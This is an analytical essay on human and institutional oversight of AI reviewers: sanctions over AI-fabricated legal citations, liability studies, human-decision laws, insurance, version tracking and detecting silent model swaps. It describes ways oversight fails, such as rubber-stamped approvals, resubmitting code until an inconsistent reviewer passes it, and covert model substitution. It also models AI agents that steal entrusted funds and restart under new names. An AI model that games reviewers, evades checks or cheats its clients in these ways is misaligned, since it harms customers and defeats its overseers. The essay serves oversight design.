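Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about filings that contain material AI made up, usually citations to cases that don't exist. By Vaquill's count, US decisions involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. These counts don't measure how often lawyers file fabrications, since far more lawyers now use AI, judges look harder for fabrications, and nobody knows how many lawyers caught them before filing. They still show that lawyers often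 skip a check that takes a few minutes per citation, even when they must sign the filing and are risking their careers.

Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a New York lawyer ran a brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 did not exist. After the judge warned him, he filed another brief citing a non-existent case. His client lost the lawsuit by default, and in October 2026 the court awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs. Like a careless signer, the lawyer treated the AI reviewers' approval as fulfilling his own duty to check the brief.

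Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a case that resembles the 36-second problem. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with fabricated authorities, but spared one of them the $3,000 sanctions. That lawyer had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for the errors anyway.

Lawyers also have little evidence to guide them when they decide how closely to check AI output. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) found that the New York court system's rules on AI call for careful review of that output and for evidence, such as error rates, that does not exist. A signer has the same problem at a deployer that has never measured its AI reviewer's miss rate.

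### What mock jurors reward

A signer who wants to avoid losing a lawsuit will do whatever jurors seem to respect, whether or not it catches defects. A study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026 tested this with 282 mock jurors. They read about a patient who suffered brain damage because a radiologist missed a bleed on a scan that an AI system had correctly flagged as abnormal. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, according to Penn State's summary, the radiologist read it twice, once before seeing the flag and once after.

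About 75% of mock jurors sided against the radiologist when the scan was read once, and 53% did when it was read twice. The patient, the scan and the error were the same, so the jurors were judging the procedure. If the two groups were equal in size, the true gap is between about 11 and 33 points, allowing for sampling error. Real jurors also hear experts and deliberate, so the gap in court could be different.

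The result gives signers a reason to read before looking at the model's verdict, a habit that also reduces automation bias. Bernstein, the lead author, told AJMC (2026) that practices must weigh the extra time two readings take against the radiologist's lower legal risk. At the payments company, an engineer would have 18 seconds for each reading. Since jurors see only the record of a first reading, an engineer with no time has a reason to record one without doing it.

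Signers also have a less healthy incentive to agree with the AI reviewer. An earlier study by the same team, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), found that a radiologist's defence was weaker when the AI system had found what the radiologist missed. When both had missed a brain bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient. Signers therefore take the greatest legal risk when they approve something the AI reviewer rejected, and share the blame when they agree with its approval.

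Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, found something similar among 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. Each read about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose and rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. When the AI system recommended the standard dose, Americans gave a doctor who followed it 5.45 and one who rejected it 4.74. When it recommended a non-standard dose, a doctor who followed it got about the same rating as one who kept to standard care.

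Hearing an error rate can change the verdict. In the earlier study, the share of participants siding with the patient when both had missed the bleed fell from half to a third once they learned how often a scan cleared by the AI system was in fact abnormal. At the payments company, the equivalent figure would be about 1 in 2,000, though the same reviewer misses 1 in 10 of the problems it should catch. Both figures are correct. A defence lawyer will quote the first, but a court needs both to decide whether the signer should have trusted the reviewer.

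### Laws that require a human decision

Some laws take the choice away from the deployer. They differ in what the person has to do:

- **Italian police.** Under Legislative Decree 160/2026, police may use AI only to support human decisions. Before they rely on its output in a measure that affects someone, designated and qualified staff must review it and leave a documented, traceable record, according to Mondaq.
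- **Dismissals in California.** SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. An employer may not discipline or dismiss anyone by relying solely on an automated system. If it relies on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the person can't, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it.
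- **Health insurance in California.** SB 1120, in force since January 2025, reserves decisions to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity for a licensed doctor or other professional competent in the clinical issue. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history.
- **Hospitals and clinics in California.** AB 1979 bars them from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

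The dismissal law comes closest to demanding real checking, because the person must review the evidence. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a system that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. A manager who finds that the employee was on protected leave has to drop the matter. But the statute doesn't define "primarily relies", so an employer can try to avoid the duty by arguing that the system was only one factor among several.

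Most of these rules protect people from a wrong decision against them, such as a dismissal or a refused treatment. They barely cover wrong approvals, so a payments company whose AI reviewer passes code has to decide for itself where a person should sign. Skipping human oversight that the law requires can be a crime. Italy's decree makes it an offence for a professional deployer of a high-risk AI system to omit it intentionally if that endangers life or safety, and the firm can face fines and exclusion from public contracts.

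### Three ways to use a signature

The right arrangement depends on how many items there are and how much a miss costs.

| | Suits | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign every item | Few items, very costly misses | Reads each one before seeing the AI verdict | Fails when volume grows |
| Sign a risk-selected share | Many items, with misses concentrated in a recognisable few | Reads the selected items properly | Depends on the selection |
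| Sign for the system | Many similar items, errors easy to undo | Approves the version, what it may pass and when to stop it | Nobody has looked at the item that went wrong |

A firm that reviews 300 expensive building plans a year can give a signer more than six hours for each. The case for having a person sign every one is strong there, and the law may require it.

The payments company could send its signer the 4,000 approvals that look riskiest, such as changes to how it moves money. That leaves 30 minutes for each. Suppose those 4,000 contain 30 of the AI reviewer's 100 misses and the signer catches half. The signer then prevents 750,000 dollars of damage for a salary of 160,000. A random 4,000 would contain about 2 misses, and the signer would catch 1 and prevent 50,000 dollars of damage. To break even, the selection has to contain about 7 misses, a little over three times as many as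 a random one.

For the rest, a named person can sign for the system. Before each new version goes into service, this person approves its test results, the kinds of change it may pass on its own and the point at which the company must withdraw it. A version lasts six months, so a full-time signer has about 1,000 hours for each. This is the one arrangement in which someone at a high-volume deployer has both a career at stake and enough time to use their judgment. It works only if that person can refuse a version and take one out of service. Otherwise they would take the blame for failures they had no power to prevent.

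Signing for the system as a whole won't satisfy a law that requires a person to examine each case, and a victim can't ask the signer why a particular change went through. The payments company would probably do best to combine system-level signing with signatures on the riskiest items.

### Signs that nobody is checking

Signing without reading shows up first in approval times. If the signer spends the same 30 seconds on a one-line change and a thousand-line change, or approves 200 items in the last hour of the day, they aren't reading. Long approval times are weaker evidence of careful reading, since anyone can leave a window open.

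Override rates need more care, because a good signer will rarely overturn an approval. If the payments company had one person sign all of the roughly 197,000 approvals and that person caught half of the misses, they would overturn only about 50 a year, or one a week. That rate, 0.025%, would be an excellent result, even though it looks like rubber-stamping. A month with no overrides would be suspicious, because a signer this good would have less than a 2% chance of one.

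The AI reviewer's rejections are better evidence of whether the signer reviews independently. About two in three are false alarms, so a signer who re-reads them independently should reverse most of them. A signer who upholds nearly all of them is probably deferring to the AI, and the mock-juror results suggest why a signer would choose to. Planting known defects among the approvals tests the signer more directly.

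When these signs appear, the first thing to change is the number of items in the queue, because a sterner warning would leave the signer with the same 36 seconds.

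## Making sure the liable firm can pay

A signature puts a person's career at stake, but the money to repair the harm from a serious miss has to come from a firm. No firm can lose more than it owns, so if a possible loss is much larger than a firm's assets, the firm has too little reason to prevent it. Economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gave the example of someone with 30,000 dollars who might cause 100,000 dollars of harm, and who will treat that accident exactly like one that costs 30,000 dollars.

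### A 20 million dollar firm and a 500 million dollar loss

Suppose a payments firm worth 20 million dollars, much smaller than the one in the earlier examples, also lets an AI reviewer approve changes. Each year there is a 1 in 500 chance that the reviewer passes a change that lets thieves take 500 million dollars from customers' accounts. The expected harm is 1 million dollars a year. But the theft would bankrupt the firm, which can lose only its 20 million, so its own expected loss is 40,000 dollars a year.

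An independent second check on every change that moves money would cost 100,000 dollars a year and halve the risk. It would prevent 500,000 dollars of expected harm but save the firm only 20,000, so a firm that considers only its own money won't buy it. In the deterrence condition, $L$ can't exceed what the firm owns, so a court award of 5 billion dollars would deter it no more than an award of 20 million. This calculation leaves out that managers may also fear for their jobs and reputations.

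Shavell points out that such a firm also takes on too much risky work. If it had to bear the full million a year, it might not let a model approve these changes at all.

The problem is less severe when a firm pays only for carelessness, because a firm that takes proper care then owes nothing. Suppose the second check cost 30,000 dollars. A firm that pays for every loss would still refuse it, since the check would save it only 20,000. A firm that pays only if it was careless would buy the check and avoid the whole 40,000. But this works only once courts have settled what counts as proper care for an AI reviewer.

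### The same limit in a contract

A provider may be worth billions, but if its contract caps its liability at a year's fees of 50,000 dollars, that is all it has at stake with that customer. Halving the chance of the 500 million dollar loss is then worth 50 dollars a year to the provider. Unlike bankruptcy, the cap also limits what the provider pays for ordinary misses.

AI legal services often have both problems. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes providers that cap their liability in their terms of service and are often early-stage companies with little money. Requiring such a provider to hold more capital or insurance would do little for its customers while the cap remains, because a liability insurer pays only what the provider legally owes.

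### Four ways to put more money at stake

The small payments firm won't insure itself fully by choice, because 96% of the premium would pay for losses that it would never have to bear. Someone else, such as a legislature or a large customer, has to insist. How much good this does depends on what the firm saves by being careful:

| Arrangement | What the firm saves each year by halving the risk |
|---|---|
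| No requirement | 20,000 dollars |
| Full insurance, with a premium that follows the risk | 500,000 dollars |
| Full insurance, with the same premium whatever the firm does | Nothing |
| 500 million dollars of its own capital | 500,000 dollars |

Requiring a firm to buy insurance can make it more or less careful. In Shavell's model, a firm that must buy full cover takes the right amount of care if the insurer can observe that care and price it, and none if the insurer can't. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that paying the premium leaves a poor firm with fewer assets to lose.

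**Minimum capital** requirements don't weaken a firm's reasons to be careful, but they shut some firms out of the market. A rule that demanded 500 million dollars would exclude a firm that could easily pay for the 1 million dollars of harm it causes in an average year. For this reason, Shavell finds that the best minimum is lower than the worst possible loss.

**A guarantee** from the deployer's parent company or the model's provider makes a richer firm pay what the deployer can't. The guarantee reduces risk to the extent that the guarantor can control the deployer. A parent can set its subsidiary's budget for review, but a provider doesn't choose which changes the model may approve, so it would probably want a say in that before signing.

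Without a guarantee, a corporate group could move its riskiest approvals into a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. Something similar happens in the US oil and gas industry. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells are especially likely to pass to firms with lower revenue, and that wells that change hands are less likely to be plugged, which leaves an environmental risk.

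A fund that grows with each approval suits frequent, moderate misses. The larger payments company could set aside 25 dollars per change to cover its 5 million dollars of misses a year. If it keeps whatever it doesn't pay out, each miss it avoids saves it 50,000 dollars. The small firm, setting aside a million dollars a year, would need 500 years to cover a rare 500 million dollar disaster, so it needs insurance or a guarantee for that.

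These requirements would be unnecessary if the people at risk knew the risk and could go elsewhere. Shavell (2005) argues that they tend to do harm when a firm's victims are its own customers, because customers pay less for a dangerous product. But people who use a payment service seldom know who or what checks its code.

### An insurer in place of a career

An insurer can provide some of the accountability that a career provides for a human reviewer. It keeps a file on the deployer and can count claims across successive versions of the AI reviewer. If several of its clients use the same model, it can also compare their losses. It can raise the premium after a bad year, inspect the firm before renewing, or refuse cover. If customers or the law insist on insurance, being refused cover is much like losing a licence.

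Premiums also help with delay, because a loss that might come in eight years hardly affects what a firm does today, while next year's bill does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes risk-based premiums as bringing expected losses forward and spreading them over time. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells this kind of insurance, but the article also notes that some insurers have underpriced risks to win market share and some have encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information.

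Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm only where something else already distorts the firm's choices, such as too few assets or overconfident founders. If a firm already faces the full cost of its errors, insurance can only make it less careful. Trout also expects insurers to help less where a product harms its buyers, who punish bad products themselves, and more with rare catastrophes that hit outsiders. When a reviewer misses a problem, it can harm both the deployer, which bought the review, and the deployer's customers, who didn't.

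An AI reviewer is easier to hold to an agreed setting than a person is. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) proposes that insurers make a fixed decision threshold a condition of cover. An insurer can't check how attentively a radiologist reads each scan, but it can require software to refuse anything below a set score. Meta's RADAR, for example, accepts a change only if it scores at least 8 out of 10. The score only helps if it tracks real defects, so the insurer still has to test the reviewer.

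A certificate of insurance is also limited evidence of a firm's quality. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) models insurance as a certificate that a firm has kept its people able to step in for an AI system. In the model, larger policies distinguish good firms from bad ones only to the extent that the insurer inspects the firms. A buyer who sees that a reviewer has $10 million of cover should therefore ask what the insurer checked.

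### Does cover make reviewers careless?

The most direct evidence comes from auditors. In *The Impact of Auditors’ Liability Insurance on Audit Quality*, Cui, Gao and colleagues studied 11,317 yearly observations of Chinese listed companies from 2019 to 2022, a period in which a new securities law sharply raised auditors' exposure to lawsuits. They compared each audit firm's insurance limit, which averaged 24% of its yearly revenue, with the quality of the accounts it passed. Their main measure of quality was the part of a company's non-cash profit that its sales and fixed assets don't explain, which may indicate that managers manipulated the figures.

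Auditors with more cover passed worse accounts, though the effect on the main measure was small. When cover was higher by one standard deviation, or about 14% of yearly revenue, unexplained profit was about 2% larger than average. The chance that the company later restated its accounts, which is more direct evidence of a missed error, was about 0.9 percentage points higher.

Cui and colleagues conclude that insured auditors put in less time and money. But the drop in time they found is only about 0.3%, a few hours on a 100-day audit, so it can't explain much. The link may also arise because careless firms buy more cover. Cui and colleagues tried to rule this out by using regional differences in how developed insurance is, but the result became only weakly significant, and regions with more insurance probably differ in other ways too.

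The link appeared only among audit firms that regulators had penalised in the previous three years. If that pattern is real, an insurer should worry most about clients with a bad record and make them bear more of each loss.

Earlier Chinese studies of audit firms' insurance, which Cui and colleagues summarise, had mixed results. One found that firms assigned more experienced auditors after buying insurance, and another found that firms with more cover corrected their clients' accounts less. Evidence on firms' own reserve funds is also mixed. Audits improved when a firm added to its fund from one year to the next, but companies whose auditors had larger funds restated their accounts more often.

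The results were more hopeful in Texas, where a 2001 law made oil and gas firms buy insurance for damage beyond their own assets. Insurers set premiums partly on a firm's safety record. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that small drillers then broke water-protection rules less often, while large ones didn't change. Some of the improvement came from the worst small firms leaving the market. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), the study *Risky business* summarizes, found that most of those firms' production moved to larger firms with better records.

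The two results fit Shavell's theory fairly well. Before the law, the small Texan drillers had too little to lose, and their insurers could look up past violations. An insurer would find it much harder to see how carefully an auditor reads a set of accounts. An AI reviewer's care could be easy or hard for an insurer to judge, depending on whether the insurer sees what the reviewer missed.

### Claims that arrive late, and all at once

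Insurers have little loss history on which to base their prices. Ordinary misses build up a record quickly, but even an insurer with 100 clients like the small payments firm would see a 1 in 500 loss only about once every five years. With a new version every six months, the reviewer would have changed ten times by then. Insurers would do better to base prices on things that last longer than a version, such as how the deployer tests each new one and how fast it withdraws a bad one.

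Shared models are a bigger problem. If the 100 clients' losses were independent, the insurer would pay an average of 100 million dollars a year, and three or more losses would occur in the same year less than once in 800 years. But suppose all 100 use the same model and one blind spot causes every loss. The average stays the same, but the insurer pays nothing for centuries and then owes 50 billion dollars at once, which would make the insurer itself judgment-proof.

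Insurers now seem to think that losses from AI are not independent. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of 400 or 500 million dollars from one company, according to the newsletter AI Central's *The coverage gap*. The industry can't price thousands of simultaneous claims from one faulty model. Some early work, such as *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (2023), marked losses from diagnostic AI as independent on a standard checklist for whether a risk is insurable.

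### What insurers were selling in late 2026

Most AI losses that insurers cover still fall under ordinary policies that don't mention AI. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, cites Aon's estimate that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent" in this way. That is changing. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms most US business insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, and is considering others for AI agents.

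National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes what the AI exclusion forms remove from general liability policies. The broadest form excludes injury, property damage and advertising harms such as defamation. Another excludes only the advertising harms, and a third excludes injury and damage from a firm's products and finished work. A carmaker whose AI reviewer approved faulty braking software could therefore owe victims compensation that its insurance doesn't cover.

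These forms matter less to the payments firm, because general liability policies don't usually cover purely financial losses. It would rely on cyber insurance or on errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in a firm's services. *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), from the law firm Jones Day, says that many AI losses still fall within such policies, but National Law Review predicts that exclusions will spread to them. AI Central reports that the insurer WR Berkley has proposed wording that would bar claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

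Brokers are resisting AI exclusions. Marsh, the largest, told insurers in October that it would advise clients to go elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. Clients may have few alternatives. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to 50 million dollars, Hindustan Times reports. That cover and the small firm's own 20 million would leave 430 million of the 500 million loss unpaid. The head of the AI insurer Testudo said that the billions of dollars of cover the biggest AI companies would buy "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". A provider that guaranteed its customers' losses would find it hard to insure the guarantee.

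Before covering a model, specialist insurers often test it in simulations to estimate how often it errs. One such insurer, Armilla, may refuse to cover medical diagnosis, according to ABP Live's *Who Pays For AI Business Blunders?*. Some makers of diagnostic AI have nevertheless taken on a doctor's liability. Digital Diagnostics, whose software detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images, has said it carries malpractice insurance itself. Its insurer can learn from missed cases at every clinic that uses the software.

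A deployer buying insurance for a reviewer should ask the insurer to test how often the reviewer misses problems, not just its overall error rate, and to tie the premium to the result. The deployer should also check whether the policy covers approvals that no person made, whether it counts a thousand losses from one bad approval as one claim or a thousand, and whether it still pays when a claim arrives years later.

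## Deciding what counts as the same reviewer

An insurer that tests a reviewer in January and sets the premium for the year assumes the reviewer will be the same in June. Anyone who relies on a track record makes the same assumption. The assumption is fairly safe for a human auditor, but an AI reviewer can change overnight without the deployer touching it. The deployer has to decide what counts as the same reviewer and keep checking that it still has that reviewer.

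### Seven things that can change a verdict

Suppose an engineer at the payments company writes code that retries a card charge when the first attempt times out. The first attempt may have gone through, so some customers will pay twice. Whether the AI reviewer catches this depends on much more than the model:

| Component | A possible change | How the defect could then get through |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The provider retrains the model | The new weights are worse at linking time-outs to double charges |
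| Instructions | Someone adds "ignore error handling" to cut false alarms | The reviewer treats the retry as out of scope |
| Retrieved documents | The page on retry rules drops out of the search results | The reviewer has no rule to check the code against |
| Tools | The test runner loses its connection to the simulated bank | The second charge no longer shows up in a test |
| Approval threshold | The company lowers the pass mark from 8 to 7 | A change that scored 7 now passes |
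| Sampling settings | The company raises the temperature, which makes the model's word choices more random | Some runs never get round to the retry |
| Serving software | The provider compresses the weights to save money | A close call tips from reject to approve |

The format of a reviewer's answers also affects its reliability. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) studied LLM judges, models that compare two answers and pick the better one. When one judge had a small reasoning budget and answered in free form, about 24% of its verdicts were unreadable, mostly because the response hit its length limit before it reached the verdict. Requiring a fixed output format nearly eliminated the problem. If a deployer's software had treated unreadable verdicts as approvals, the deployer would have had a very bad reviewer for reasons unrelated to the model's skill.

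Rephrasing the question can also change the result. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges often gave one answer the higher score but preferred the other in a direct comparison.

### Giving each version a name

The payments company can fix a version in four steps:

1. It asks the provider for a dated version of the model. A general name such as "latest" lets the provider swap the model at any time.
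2. It computes a hash of everything it holds itself: the instructions, document collection, tool code, threshold and settings. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character.
3. It combines these hashes with the provider's version name into one identifier and attaches that identifier to every verdict.
4. It can't hash weights that it can't see, so it stores the model's outputs on a fixed set of prompts and uses these as a fingerprint.

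A platform can withdraw a dated version of a model. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the cloud platform withdrew the older one during the study. A deployer should therefore run any test whose results it may want later while the version is still available.

### Changes that the provider doesn't announce

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for checking a hosted model against a reference. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so anyone with enough computing power can run the originals as a reference. The test collects texts from the hosted model and the original on the same prompts, then counts how many positions differ between pairs of texts. If texts from the two sources differ from each other more than texts from the same source do, the hosted model has probably changed.

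In simulations with about ten texts per prompt, the test detected compressed and watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model), and 11 differed from Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

The payments company probably rents a model whose weights are secret, so it has to compare the model's current outputs with its earlier ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test cheap enough to run every hour. The test sends the letter "x", requests one token back, and records the log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each of several tokens. These numbers vary a little between identical requests, so the test compares their averages over two batches of requests. At GPT-4.1 prices,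 a year of hourly checks costs about 14 cents, compared with 146 dollars for the method of Gao and colleagues.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a reviewer in service for six months has about a one in three chance of changing at least once. The rate varied a lot between providers, and OpenAI's endpoints had no suspected changes. Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

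The method needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned them. *You've Changed* (2025) describes a test that needs only ordinary text, and suggests that developers share the cost of collecting that text through community-run observatories.

Resellers are a greater risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial services that resell access to well-known models and found that one endpoint sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a much cheaper model. A reseller can also replace the model for only part of the traffic, a practice called dilution in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026). That paper also cites work showing that someone can train a weaker model to pass a fingerprint test.

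Tests can also raise an alarm when the model is unchanged. Miao (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, detected most substitutions among 16 models with 250 requests per audit, but changing the configuration alone could trigger the test. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that when an honest provider adds instructions, a text-based test can wrongly indicate that the model was swapped. It proposes using the model's choice of tools as the fingerprint instead.

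Such an alarm is unfair to the provider but may still be useful to a deployer, because hidden instructions can change verdicts as much as new weights can. In 2025, according to Chauvin and colleagues, changed instructions reached users of the Grok chatbot on X in three separate incidents. When a test raises an alarm, the payments company should rerun its reviewer on defects it already knows about, because the company cares whether the verdicts have changed.

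### A reviewer that disagrees with itself

To tell whether a reviewer's verdicts have changed, the company first needs to know how often they differ between runs of the same version. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times on each item, with the version fixed and the temperature at zero, a setting many people expect to give identical answers. The *flip rate*, the chance that two runs on the same item give different verdicts, ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another.

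An average flip rate doesn't show whether disagreements are concentrated in a few items. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of 4.9% on one benchmark, but it gave the same verdict every time on 87.5% of the items. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The likely cause is tiny rounding differences that depend on which other requests the provider's servers are handling, but Ayyagari didn't test this.

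Newer judges' verdicts also vary between runs. The figures in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) show that on one benchmark a single run matched the majority verdict 97.9% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 96.5% for GPT-5.4. These judges compared answers, so a model that approves code may be more or less consistent.

An inconsistent reviewer makes it easy to get a bad change approved by resubmitting it. If the reviewer approves a defective change two times in five, submitting the same code three times has a 78% chance of getting at least one approval. The company should therefore keep a rejection in force until the code changes or a person overrules it.

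To measure flips, the company can run the reviewer at least five times on each of a few hundred real changes, including some that scored close to the pass mark. It should record the share of changes whose verdict varies between runs and how evenly the verdicts split. More runs reveal more of these changes, so comparisons between versions need the same number of runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses flip rates to recommend how many runs to do.

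A low flip rate doesn't mean the reviewer is right, since a reviewer that approved everything would never flip. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score three times running on 97.3% of items and Qwen2.5-7B on 92.3%, but LLaMA's scores agreed less with human ratings than Qwen's did.

### When the record starts again

Strictly, a change to any component makes a new version. But a team that edits its instructions every week would create 26 versions in six months, and the 500 serious defects that arrive in that time would leave about 19 for each, too few to learn much from. The payments company needs rules that keep a useful record without crediting one reviewer with another's results:

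- **New weights** always restart the record. Even the step from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 reversed the order of about 5 of the 45 pairs of models that Ayyagari had the judges rank on one benchmark.
- **New instructions, tools or sampling settings** create a new version linked to the old one. The old record is background information until the new version has results of its own on the same known defects.
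- **A new threshold** needn't restart the record if the company stored the reviewer's scores, because it can work out which known defects would have passed at the new mark.
- **Routine document updates** keep the record going, with a dated copy of the collection. Replacing most of the collection counts as a new version.
- **A suspected change by the provider** freezes the record on the day of the alarm. The record resumes if verdicts on known defects differ no more than the flip rate would predict.

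The company should write down its rules for what counts as the same reviewer before any record goes bad. An engineer has a reason to call the next small edit a new version if the reviewer has just missed an expensive defect, and to call a major rewrite a small edit if the reviewer has a good record.

### Why a good name keeps a seller honest

The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained in 1981 how a seller can stay honest when no court enforces quality. Buyers pay somewhat more than the product costs to make. A seller who cheats saves money on the next few sales but then loses the buyers and the extra income. The seller therefore earns more by staying honest if that lost income is worth more than the saving.

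Reputation only works if buyers can recognise a returning cheat. In 2001, Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied online communities where anyone with a bad reputation could return under a new name. The community's best defence is to distrust all newcomers until they have behaved well for a while. That deters cheats, but it also penalises honest newcomers.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) combines the two ideas in a model of AI agents that sell services. Each agent has a score and a history showing how much evidence supports the score, and both attract customers. In every period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or takes part of the money entrusted to it and starts again with a damaged or new reputation.

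When reputations change very slowly, the model gives a simple condition. An agent that would behave honestly under a new name stays honest under its present one if

$$\frac{(f-ak)\,v}{1-\beta} \;\ge\; (\theta-k)\,v - r + \frac{\beta\,(f-ak)\,v_0}{1-\beta}$$

Here $v$ is the value of the business entrusted to the agent each year, $f$ is its fee as a share of that value, and $\theta$ is the share it could steal. The agent posts a deposit worth a share $k$ of the business and loses the deposit if it cheats. Locking up the deposit costs a share $a$ of its value each year. Restarting under a new name costs $r$, and the new name attracts business worth $v_0$. As before, $\beta$ is the yearly discount factor. The left side is the value of staying honest forever, and the right side is the value of cheating once and then working honestly under the new name.

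### Honest or gone

Suppose a firm runs an AI service that reviews payments worth 1 million dollars a year for a 6% fee. The firm could approve fraudulent payments and keep 700,000 dollars. A new name would cost 50,000 dollars and attract only 1% of the old business. These proportions come from Gatta and colleagues' baseline, with a discount factor of 0.9 and no deposit.

Honest work is worth 60,000 dollars a year forever, or 600,000 dollars today. Cheating is worth 700,000 dollars, minus 50,000 for the restart, plus 5,400 of honest income under the new name. The firm gains 55,400 dollars by cheating. Changing one thing at a time gives:

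| | Staying honest (dollars) | Cheating and restarting (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 600,000 | 655,400 |
| Restarting costs 110,000 dollars | 600,000 | 595,400 |
| The firm posts a 100,000 dollar deposit | 570,000 | 555,130 |
| The new name keeps half the old business | 600,000 | 3,350,000 |

A higher restart cost or a deposit is enough to keep this firm honest. The deposit is assumed to cost 3% a year, so honest work is worth less in that row. In the model, a larger deposit never raises the effort an honest agent puts into quality, and can lower it. The sensible deposit is therefore the smallest one that keeps the firm honest, about 79,000 dollars here.

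In the last row, the firm can easily take a new name and cheat under it every year, so the condition above no longer applies and cheating becomes far more profitable. Even a more patient firm, with a discount factor of 0.95, would cheat if half its business followed it to a new name, although it would stay honest in the starting case.

A better reputation can also make cheating more tempting, because it brings in more money to steal. In the starting case, the firm would stay honest while it handled less than about 446,000 dollars a year and start cheating once it had won enough trust to handle more. A buyer who takes a long clean record as proof of safety could therefore be wrong when the most money is at stake.

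These results are calculated from a theory that Gatta and colleagues haven't tested on real markets. The simple condition also becomes less accurate as reputations change faster. In the theory, cheating damages an agent's reputation immediately, but a miss can take eight months to surface, and a cheat could keep earning under the old name until then. Few providers will steal from their customers, but the same reasoning applies to one that quietly serves a cheaper model at full price.

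### How a new version name sheds a bad record

AI reviewers are close to the last row of the table. When a provider replaces a version, most of its customers move to the new one, often automatically. Suppose a version missed 18% of serious defects after the provider promised 10%. Once the provider replaces it, the new version has no known misses. If buyers look only at the version, a bad record does the provider very little harm.

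The payments company should therefore file each miss under three names: the version's, the provider's and the deployer's. The version's record shows how well this particular reviewer works. The provider's record covers its earlier versions, including the ones it withdrew, so a buyer can see that three of the last four missed more than promised. The deployer is included because it wrote the instructions and set the threshold, and could otherwise escape a bad record by editing a sentence of the instructions.

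A provider can also change its company name or sell through a new subsidiary, but this is harder than changing a version number and often leaves a public trace. Judging a new version by its provider's history may be unfair if that version did fix the problem. The fair approach is to show the provider's record alongside the one the new version builds for itself.

### Identifiers and public registries

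Filing records under the right names is harder when several firms each use their own names. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a shared form of identification. Each ID would have one part for the system and one for the instance, and would link to information such as test results and past incidents. An aircraft's tail number similarly leads to its maintenance history.

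The system part of the ID would change whenever the underlying model changed. A fine-tuned model would get a new ID linked to the original's, which would stop a provider from hiding the original's bad record by retraining it slightly. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, starting where AI systems can do the most damage, such as in large financial transactions. A bank could ask for the reviewer's ID before accepting a payment the reviewer had approved.

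A digital signature can show who issued an ID, and other techniques can tie the ID to a particular output, but neither shows that the information in the ID is true. Chan and colleagues point out that OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the document that described the system. People who run models on their own computers could skip IDs, and detailed IDs could reveal private information about users. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) leaves open whether an ID scheme also needs a public registry or a system for reviewing agents.

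ERC-8004, a registry design proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a permanent entry and lets clients attach public feedback to it. Others can add proofs about how the agent runs. Each marketplace decides how to turn the feedback into a score.

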